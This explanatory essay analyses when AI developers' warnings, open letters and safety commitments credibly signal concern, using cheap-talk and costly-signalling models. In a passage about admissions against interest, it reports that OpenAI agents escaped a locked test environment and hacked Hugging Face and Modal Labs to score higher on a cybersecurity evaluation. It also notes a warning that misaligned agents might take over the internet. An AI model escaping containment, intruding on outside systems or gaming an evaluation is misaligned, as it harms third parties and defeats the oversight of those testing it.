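# When public statements and open letters by AI developers are credible signals of concern

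## Which statements are at issue, and what makes one credible

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their executives and staff, have issued public statements about the dangers of their own work. Some are warnings that AI could cause human extinction, while others are promises to test models before release or appeals to governments to slow the whole industry. Meanwhile, the companies have kept building more capable systems, so readers have to work out whether the speaker believes the statement and whether the speaker will act on it.

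Outsiders cannot directly check much of what AI companies know about their systems. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, current and former employees wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The signers added that the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. A signal is a statement or act from which a listener infers something that the sender knows and the listener does not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined a version of this problem in October 2023, asking how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions in a field where private firms lead and may have different motives from their home state.

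### The statements in order of date

- 22 March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined AI scientists in signing a single sentence, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
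- 21 July 2023: Seven companies made the promises set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), among them security testing before release.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a policy on severe risks.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies not to silence or punish staff who raise concerns about risk.
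- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.
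- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Signature counts change over time. When Kahn (2023) reported on the pause letter on 29 March, a week after the date on its page, it had just over 1,100 signers, and the total later passed 31,000. The UK government added further organisations to the Seoul list in February 2025. Reports of who signed also need checking against the original documents. Berkowitz described Musk as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Kahn had named him among the signers in 2023.

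### Kinds of statement and kinds of sender

An open letter is a short text that a few people draft and many sign. Signers must accept or reject the wording as a whole, so a signature shows that someone could accept the text but reveals little about which part mattered to them. Some open letters from the industry are not warnings. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, a letter organised by Microsoft argued against restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind that letter, with OpenAI among the later signers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are compatible, but Pachocki signed as an individual, so it would be inaccurate to say that OpenAI signed both letters.

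A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House text of July 2023 contains eight, some much easier for an outsider to check than others. For example, whether a company ran external security tests before a release has a definite answer, but it is much harder to determine whether the company has been "prioritizing research" on the risks to society.

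A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI adopted one in 2023, before the Seoul summit, as one of its executives noted in the UK government's press release on the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). At Seoul, every signer without a framework committed to publish one. According to the UK government text, each framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and describe how the company will keep risks below them and what it will do when a model reaches one. In the extreme, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. That is a strong promise on paper, but the companies define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve" so long as they explain the change in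 public.

Executive essays have a single author and are much longer. Amodei published two in 2026, a January essay of 19,000 words by Semafor's count and the September essay of about 3,800. A resignation letter combines a statement with an act. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing in September 2024, William Saunders said he had left OpenAI because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own (Saunders, 2024). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with posts that reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

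A statement's credibility depends as much on who makes it as on its form. A company can bind its own conduct, but lawyers and communications staff review its statements, and it is not obvious whose belief they express. An executive can hold a belief and also direct the company, so an executive's statements are more useful, but the motives behind them are more mixed. Employees often know the systems firsthand but cannot commit their employer to anything, and the personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent any company's views. Former employees have no say over the company's conduct, their knowledge becomes outdated, and confidentiality agreements may still restrict what they can disclose. Four of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter worked at OpenAI when it appeared, and all four signed anonymously.

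These categories overlap. Amodei appears among the "employees" who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although as a chief executive he can do several of the things the other signers can only ask for.

### Belief, promise and request

Philosophers of language have long distinguished what a sentence describes from what a speaker does by saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* lists requests, warnings and promises among such acts. For statements about AI, it is useful to distinguish between expressing a belief about danger, making a promise about one's own conduct, and asking others to act.

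The 2023 extinction statement is almost entirely a statement of belief, since its one sentence names a global priority without asking anyone in particular to act. The White House and Seoul texts consist mainly of promises. The pause letter, the 2024 employee letter, the superintelligence statement and *Pacing the Frontier* all centre on requests, with beliefs offered as the reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) combined all three and kept them fairly distinct. He believes that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He promises that Anthropic will give embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with employee-like access, a continuing view of its safety practices. He asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments to seek an agreement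 with authoritarian states. Evaluator access is the essay's only unilateral commitment, while slowing down, the subject of its title, depends on the requests.

Evidence on one of the three often doesn't settle the others. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but wrote in 2026 that the idea of a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. So he sincerely believed in the danger but did not want the pause that thousands of others were requesting. Two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, did sign the pause letter. It asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", but had no clause on what a signer would do if the other laboratories carried on.

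Promises are weak evidence of belief for a different reason. A company could keep every one of them without its managers expecting any catastrophe. It might test its models and label AI-generated images because customers want it to, or because it hopes to head off a law.

The most confusing case is a firm that says it fears an AI race but keeps racing. Suppose its managers believe that rapid development by everyone endangers everyone. If their firm alone stops, its rivals continue, so the danger falls only a little, while the firm loses revenue, researchers and influence over how the technology develops. If the managers also think they are more careful than their rivals, they may believe that stopping would make matters worse. They would prefer that all firms slow down together, but they keep building until somebody can arrange that. Amodei argued along these lines, writing that abstaining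 from building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The January essay had contained the same tension, and two different readings of it can both be right. Semafor summarised it as advice that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid disaster, while Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as essentially an affirmation of racing.

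The argument is coherent, but managers with no fear at all would also keep building and could use the same reasoning as cover, so a firm's decision to keep building is weak evidence of what its managers believe. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a blunter test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", that is, for rules that suit the companies already in the lead. This test is too harsh, since a sincere firm that expected its rivals to overtake it would fail. A fairer test is whether a firm takes steps that barely weaken its competitive position and need nobody else's agreement. Giving access to embedded evaluators may be such a step, and a firm that refused even that could hardly cite competition as the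 reason.

People who share a belief also disagree about what to do about it. Coxon resigned, accusing both former employers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon's resignation therefore does not show that the colleagues who stayed were unworried.

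A statement can be credible evidence of what its author thinks even if the author is wrong, so its credibility does not bear directly on whether AI is dangerous.

### Credibility as a likelihood ratio

A statement is credible, in the sense that matters here, to the extent that a concerned sender is more likely to make it than an unconcerned one. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the statement from a concerned sender divided by its probability from an unconcerned sender. Bayes' rule then tells the listener how far to move:

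odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a given sender is concerned. Among 1,000 such senders, 300 would be concerned and 700 would not. If 80% of the concerned senders and 60% of the unconcerned ones would sign a certain letter, there would be 240 concerned signers and 420 unconcerned ones. A signature would therefore raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 240/660, or about 36%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.33, so the listener learns very little from the signature.

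Now suppose that 40% of concerned senders and 5% of unconcerned ones would make a different statement. Then 120 concerned senders and 35 unconcerned ones make it, and the probability that a sender who makes it is concerned rises to 120/155, or about 77%. The ratio of the two percentages is 8. This second statement is stronger evidence than the first, even though most concerned senders would not make it.

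Silence is also evidence, but here the first letter is more informative than the second statement. A sender who declines to sign the first letter is concerned with probability 60/340, about 18%, while one who does not make the second statement is concerned with probability 180/845, about 21%. When signing is easy and common, a missing signature can change a listener's estimate more than a signature would. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed the extinction statement, and on these numbers that absence would deserve more attention than any single signature. It would deserve less if Meta's leaders had objected only to the wording, or if nobody had asked them to sign.

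Listeners cannot observe these percentages directly, so they have to estimate them from what each kind of sender stands to gain or lose. Sceptics and sympathisers tend to argue about different halves of the fraction. Sceptics suspect hype, regulatory capture or an eye on the coming election, all of which are reasons an unconcerned sender might issue a warning anyway, and so raise the denominator. The confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation described in the 2024 letter are reasons a concerned employee might keep quiet, and so lower the numerator. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender loses nothing by making, that binds no one and that cannot be checked when it is made. It often leaves the two figures close together, though formal models show that it can sometimes be informative. A costly signal widens the gap between the figures because it involves a loss that a sincere sender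 will accept and an insincere one will not.

Two people who agree about how informative a letter is can still disagree about its signers if they started with different estimates. After a statement with a likelihood ratio of 8, a listener who began at 5% ends at about 30%, and one who began at 70% ends at about 95%.

Each ratio also applies to only one question. Amodei's essay may be good evidence that he fears the present pace of development, but it is close to uninformative about whether Anthropic would slow down alone, because an executive with no intention of doing so could have written the same text.

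Multiplying the ratios for several statements wrongly assumes that each speaker decided independently. On 12 September, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay after an hour, Altman after two and a half hours, and Hassabis that evening. Once the first chief executive had spoken, agreeing became safer and silence more noticeable, whether or not an executive was concerned. Each later endorsement was therefore weaker evidence of concern than it would have been had it come first.

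## When costless statements can still inform

Most of the statements that AI companies and their staff have issued were easy to make. Signing a letter takes a minute, and nobody fines an executive whose warning turns out to be exaggerated. These statements can still be informative, because listeners may act on them in ways that affect the speaker, which sometimes gives the speaker a reason to be truthful.

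Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrated this with a job applicant called Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. Suppose the employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally would be miserable in the wrong one. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Sally's claim is costless in both cases but self-signalling only in the first.

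Costless statements also inform people in real markets. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Buyers infer from a round price that the seller is in a hurry, and a patient seller would not want to give that impression.

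AI companies mostly fall between Sally's two cases. A company and a government both want to avoid catastrophe, but they may disagree about how strongly to respond to a given level of danger.

### The Crawford and Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this mixture of shared and conflicting interests. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version, restated here in terms of danger. The true level of danger, t, is between 0 and 1, and the listener initially considers every value equally likely. The sender observes t and sends a message, and the listener hears it and chooses a strength of response, y. The listener loses (y − t)², so wants the response to match the danger. The sender loses (y − t − b)², so wants a response stronger than the listener's ideal by a fixed amount b, the bias. Both agree that more danger calls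 for a stronger response, and the listener knows b.

Exact reporting fails whenever the sender's bias, b, is above zero. If the listener believed every number, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who observed a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the response they wanted. The listener would then start subtracting 0.05, and the sender would add more in response.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at a cut-point t₁. A listener who hears "low" does best to respond at the middle of the lower range, t₁/2, and one who hears "high" responds at (1 + t₁)/2. A sender who observes exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the two messages, so that sender's ideal response, t₁ + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

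t₁ + b = ½ × [t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.05, the cut-point is 0.40. A sender who observes 0.38 would like a response of 0.43, but can only get 0.20 by saying "low" or 0.70 by saying "high". The sender does better by truthfully saying "low", which falls short by 0.23, than by exaggerating, which overshoots by 0.27.

The same reasoning allows more than two messages. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the rule for successive cut-points as aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. When b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last, and three ranges of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 fill the scale, with cut-points near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth range is impossible because, even if the first had zero length, the other three would have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

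Applying the rule to other biases shows how quickly communication deteriorates. The last column shows how much the listener's average squared error falls, compared with hearing nothing, when the sender uses as many messages as possible.

| Bias b | Most messages | Cut-points | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
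| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Sobel and Crawford proved that, under fairly general conditions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which range contains the truth. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect steps in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

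However small the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the listener learns nothing. The sender has no reason to avoid talking at random because the listener ignores every message, and the listener is right to ignore messages that are random. Economists call this babbling. The model shows when a costless statement could inform, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Farrell and Rabin found babbling implausible where people share a language and have no incentive to lie. In their account, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

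Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model both sides do better when the messages are more informative. So refusing to believe anything AI companies say would harm the listener as well as the companies. It could also be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects nobody to listen has little reason to choose its words carefully.

### Why statements against interest inform more

In the example with b = 0.05, the sender is biased towards alarm, meaning it wants a stronger response than the listener does. The most alarming of the three messages covers everything from 0.47 to 1, more than half the scale, while the most reassuring covers only 0 to 0.13. The listener has to interpret the alarming message loosely because the sender is tempted to overuse it.

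If the sender instead wants a response 0.05 weaker than the listener's ideal, the ranges reverse, with cut-points near 0.53 and 0.87. Reassuring messages are then vague and alarming ones are precise. Without a message, the listener would respond at 0.50. The top message raises that to 0.73 if the sender is biased towards alarm and to 0.93 if the sender is biased towards reassurance. With the same two senders, the bottom message lowers it to 0.07 and 0.27 respectively.

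This is a precise version of the ordinary rule that people should give more weight to statements against interest, which push the listener away from the response the speaker's bias favours. Few speakers would make such a statement unless they believed it, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small. But the alarm-biased sender's warning still moves the listener almost halfway from 0.50 to the maximum. A known bias towards alarm is a reason to discount a warning, but not to dismiss it unless the bias is at least a quarter of the whole scale.

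When applied to AI, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the listener knows the speaker's bias. Observers disagree about the size and even the direction of AI companies' bias.

### Which way AI companies lean

Several motives could bias a company's statements, and some of them push both ways:

- Attracting investment favours alarm about what models can do, because a dangerous capability is also an impressive one. It discourages any suggestion that the company cannot control its product or should sell less of it.
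- Attracting staff favours alarm if the company wants researchers who worry about safety, and reassurance if it wants people who would rather not build something hazardous.
- Shaping regulation favours alarm if the company expects new rules to burden its smaller competitors most, and reassurance if it expects them to delay its own releases.
- Avoiding liability favours reassurance or silence, especially about faults in products already on sale, since an admission may later help someone suing the company.
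- Calming the public favours reassurance.

These incentives alone do not show that they shaped a particular statement, but they do suggest that a company's bias depends on the subject. When an executive warns that AI in general may become dangerous, the investment motive and perhaps the regulatory one favour the warning, and liability hardly matters. Liability and public relations both discourage a company from admitting that its own system has already caused harm, so such an admission is more informative.

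OpenAI made an admission of this kind on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman also said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The admission was only partly against OpenAI's interest, because the victims might have reported the intrusions anyway and the episode also showed how capable its agents were.

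Calls for a slowdown are harder to classify. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to the AI narrative, so an executive who tells investors that AI development should slow is questioning the growth they are paying for. But the executive usually asks for a slowdown that would bind every competitor too, which threatens the company's position much less than slowing alone would.

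Whether a costless statement is informative also depends on who hears it. Wolitzky describes a sender who is biased upwards relative to one listener and downwards relative to another, and who may therefore be truthful in public but not in private. An AI company would like investors to think its systems are powerful and regulators to think they are safe. An exaggeration that pleases one group may worry the other, so the company has less reason to exaggerate in public than in a private briefing. But a company that would be frank with a regulator in private may have such strong reasons to mislead its rivals that its public statements become uninformative, so a confidential report would be more informative than an open letter.

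### Promises and invitations to slow down

A warning is about facts that the speaker cannot change by talking, but a promise is about the speaker's own future choices, so Farrell and Rabin add a second test for promises. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. For example, someone who wants company at dinner might tell a friend which of several equally good restaurants they will go to. This message passes both tests, because the speaker will go where they expect the friend to be.

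Axios described the position of the AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a partner who promises to work hard has no reason to keep the promise. Each also wants the other to work hard, whether or not they plan to do so themselves. If slowing down works the same way, a chief executive's statement that "we will slow down if you do" is nearly worthless.

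Companies that fear a catastrophe might prefer a joint slowdown even to racing ahead alone. Their situation would then resemble the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects help does best by keeping it. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt the stag, which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of his argument but suspected that talking would help the hunters cooperate anyway.

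In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed that letter, made a similar case about China. O'Callahan argued that AI safety is as much in the Chinese Communist Party's interest as in anyone's, so there is no need to assume that its statements about it are insincere. A shared interest makes cooperation possible, but a government that intended to race would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to slow down. This is presumably why O'Callahan also called for verification.

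Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that proposes to its only competitor that both cut output to raise prices. The proposing firm would like its competitor to agree even if it plans to cheat. They note that the proposal would become self-signalling if cheating left a firm sufficiently worse off than never cooperating. By the same logic, a company that asks for a slowdown with inspections and heavy penalties gives better evidence of its intentions than one that asks for a slowdown on trust, because a company planning to cheat would not want the penalties.

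### Several speakers with different biases

A listener who distrusts one sender may learn more by consulting another with the opposite bias. In *A model of expertise*, the economists Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert helps if, and only if, the two are biased in opposite directions, and that even then the decision-maker does not learn everything.

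Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that full revelation is generically possible when there is more than one question and more than one sender, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose one company has a stake in how the government treats hacking risks but not biological risks, and another company has the reverse. The government can believe each company on the question where that company has no stake. If both have stakes in both questions, but in different proportions, each company is still neutral on some combination of the two, and the government can ask it about that combination. The method fails if the two biases lie along a single line, even in opposite directions. Wolitzky also reports later work by Ambrus and Takahashi, who found that full revelation can fail when the possible states of the world are bounded, and he considers partial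 revelation the more realistic outcome.

A long list of signatures from the same few AI companies is therefore less persuasive than its length suggests. Krishna and Morgan's result overstates the problem, because they assumed that each expert already knows everything. Employees work on different systems, so a thousand of them know more than one does. But if they share an employer's incentives, extra signatures don't correct the bias they have in common.

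Agreement between opponents is more useful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman dismissed the presentation as "fear-based marketing" (quoted in Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*), but this was weak evidence of hype because a competitor has an obvious reason to belittle a rival's model. By late July, Axios reported, Altman was telling journalists that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. Agreement from a former sceptic and direct competitor is better evidence than another endorsement from within Anthropic. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had no stake in the policy, but the same rules might suit both companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*.

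### Are the warnings hype or a bid for regulatory capture?

Critics who call the warnings hype argue that saying a product could be dangerous is another way of claiming it is powerful. Others, including Sacks, suspect that developers are seeking regulatory capture.

O'Callahan replied that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the other signers he knew were sincere. He suspected that the accusations come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. His testimony is some evidence, since he has met these people and most critics haven't. But he is not a disinterested witness, because he signed the statement himself, and he could vouch only for the signers he knew. His guess about the critics' psychology does not answer their argument.

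The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes Norbert Wiener's 1960 article on the moral and technical consequences of automation and I. J. Good's 1966 essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine", both written decades before any of today's AI companies existed. The companies therefore did not invent the subject to sell products, though they could still use it for marketing.

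The hype theory also overlooks that warnings can hurt a laboratory commercially. In Ding's model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders fix the problem, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, even after accounting for rivals' reactions, if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone. External rewards, presumably including investor enthusiasm, can overturn this result, so the critics are right to ask who profits from a warning.

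Ding's model also shows that a warning can be entirely true and still work as an advertisement. In the Mythos case, whether the software vulnerabilities existed did not depend on Anthropic's motives for announcing them. The charge of hype is stronger against forecasts that nobody can yet check.

Regulatory capture is easier to test for by looking at what a company proposes. A company seeking protection from competitors would probably favour rules with fixed compliance costs that a large firm can absorb and a small one cannot. Limits on only the most advanced systems affect the leading companies first, though such limits could still preserve their lead by stopping competitors from catching up. A general call to slow down, without specific rules, is consistent with both self-protection and sincere concern.

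Even if the critics' argument is completely right, it does not support the conclusion they sometimes draw, that an executive who issues a warning is not worried. If an unconcerned executive is exactly as likely to issue a warning as a concerned one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should not change. A warning would be evidence that the executive is not worried only if unconcerned executives were more likely to issue one. A profit motive does not show that they are, because concerned executives have the same motive.

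## When a cost makes a statement credible

Concerned and unconcerned executives may both profit from issuing a warning, so to tell them apart, listeners need the warning to carry a cost that only concerned executives would accept. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cost has this effect, using the example of job applicants whose ability an employer cannot observe.

In Spence's example, an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1, and the employer pays applicants whatever it expects them to produce. An amount of education y costs a less able worker y but an able worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y* of education and 1 to the rest. Meeting the requirement then raises anyone's pay by 1, so less able workers won't meet it if y* is more than 1, and able workers will if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and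 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

For a cost to make a statement credible, it must be more than an insincere sender gains from being believed and less than a sincere sender gains. Spence's two groups gain the same amount and face different costs, but the condition also applies when the costs are the same and the gains differ.

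Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is dangerous and delays the release. Being believed is worth 6 to a concerned firm, because governments and rivals might then take precautions it wants. It is worth 4 to an unconcerned firm, which gains only goodwill. If the delay costs 5, the concerned firm gains 1 by delaying and the unconcerned firm would lose 1, so only the concerned firm delays. But if the warning also attracts new investment worth 2, the net cost falls to 3 and both firms delay.

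| Cost of delay | New investment | Net cost | Concerned firm's net gain | Unconcerned firm's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 | Concerned firm only |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 | Concerned firm only |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

The gains in the table apply only if listeners treat the delay as a sign of concern, and they have no reason to do so once both kinds of firm are delaying. In this example, any new investment above 1 spoils the signal. Spence allowed for this in a footnote, advising that any other returns from education be added to the wage. He also warned that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may stop working as a signal.

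A higher cost does not always make a statement more credible. Spence showed that once a requirement is high enough to deter the less able, raising it further improves the sorting "not one bit" and only wastes resources. Listeners judging an AI company do not know the 6 and the 4, so a larger cost gives them some protection against underestimating what an unconcerned firm stands to gain. But a firm's refusal of a very expensive delay does not show that it is unconcerned, since a concerned firm would also refuse at a net cost of 7.

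Spence also described a stable outcome in which employers assume the worst of anyone without a qualification, so all applicants get it and employers learn nothing from it. Safety frameworks may now work this way. Sixteen companies agreed at Seoul to publish one, so publishing hardly distinguishes a company from its competitors, though failing to publish would stand out.

The condition can also fail when an insincere sender gains more from being believed than a sincere one. An unconcerned firm that wants to prevent regulation might value a reputation for caution more than a concerned firm that would welcome regulation. If being believed were worth 6 to the unconcerned firm and 4 to the concerned one, no delay could distinguish them, because the unconcerned firm would accept any delay that the concerned one would.

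*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty between states. It examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, because it would then have the chance to dominate its rivals. An aggressive state would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained one would. A sacrifice can distinguish the two only if its size depends on what the state does later.

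### Four ways of paying

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways national leaders can make a threat or commitment costly. Leaders tie hands by making a public promise, and suffer only if they break it. They sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

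In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that sunk costs are immediate and unconditional, while the costs of tying hands come later and are conditional. Combining these properties in the other two possible ways gave Quek two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of the sender's later conduct | Example for an AI company |
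|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Money already spent on safety research |
| Tying hands | Later | The price falls due only if the sender breaks its word | Published capability thresholds |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Regular outside audits |
| Reducible cost | At once | The sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit held by a third party |

Safety spending looks like a sunk cost, since a company cannot recover last year's research budget whatever it does next. But safety research often has commercial value too, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. The part of the budget that an unconcerned firm would have spent anyway is no evidence of concern. Pure sunk costs also seem to be rare among governments. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases, and argued that states would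 rather spend the money on something useful than burn it. (The Altman here is the political scientist Dan Altman.)

Published thresholds are the clearest example of tying hands. A company loses little by announcing which capabilities would make it withhold a model, but if it later releases such a model anyway, customers, staff and regulators can punish it. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs. Suppose an unconcerned firm gains 4 if its promise is believed, and would lose 5 by keeping the promise but only 3 by breaking it. The firm does best to make the promise and then break it. If it would instead lose 5 by breaking the promise and only 2 by keeping it, it does best to promise and comply. Listeners can then rely on the promise, but they can't infer from it whether the firm is worried.

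Audience costs work only if somebody notices the breach, cares about it and still has the power to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that other states could do much to a country whose AI had given it overwhelming power. They call this the power shift problem. A milder version applies to companies, since a firm that expected its next model to make it far more successful might not be deterred by bad publicity. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the sender's intentions change after the promise. A company's new managers or shareholders may care less about its old commitments. The Seoul text also allows a company to revise its thresholds, and a company that withdraws a pledge before breaking it may be punished much less.

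Regular outside audits are an installment cost. They take staff time and fees, and they risk embarrassing the company, for as long as the arrangement lasts. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in 2026 would be another installment cost. Quek points out that listeners may discount such costs because they lie in the future and the sender may stop bearing them. For example, audits that cost 1 a year for six years add up to 6. If the company has a 20% chance of dropping them before each renewal, the expected total is only about 3.7, which is less than the 4 an unconcerned firm gains from being believed. An unconcerned firm that planned to quit after the first audit would bear a cost of only 1.

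Announcing an audit programme is weak evidence of concern, and the evidence gets stronger with each audit the company completes. Quek suggests that a sender that can stop paying may also need to tie its hands. A company could do this by signing a long contract with a heavy penalty for leaving early.

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. One of Quek's examples is President Kennedy's evacuation of the families of US personnel from the base at Guantánamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The evacuation was expensive and disruptive at the time, but it made Kennedy's threat more credible because it would have reduced American losses if fighting had broken out.

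For promises of restraint, Patell and Guest propose escrow, in which a third party holds the sender's assets and returns them only if the sender keeps its word. An AI company might deposit money as security for a promise not to release a model above a certain threshold. It would lose the whole deposit if it broke the promise, but only the temporary use of the money if it kept it. A sincere firm can therefore put up a deposit larger than the cost of any delay it could afford. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that improved credibility even when they were small.

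Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms, but they note that escrow has little precedent for this purpose and that even a large deposit might be small compared with the gains from powerful AI. The parties would also have to agree on who decides whether the company has kept its word. Like a strong audience cost, a large enough deposit can also make an unconcerned firm behave well without revealing its lack of concern.

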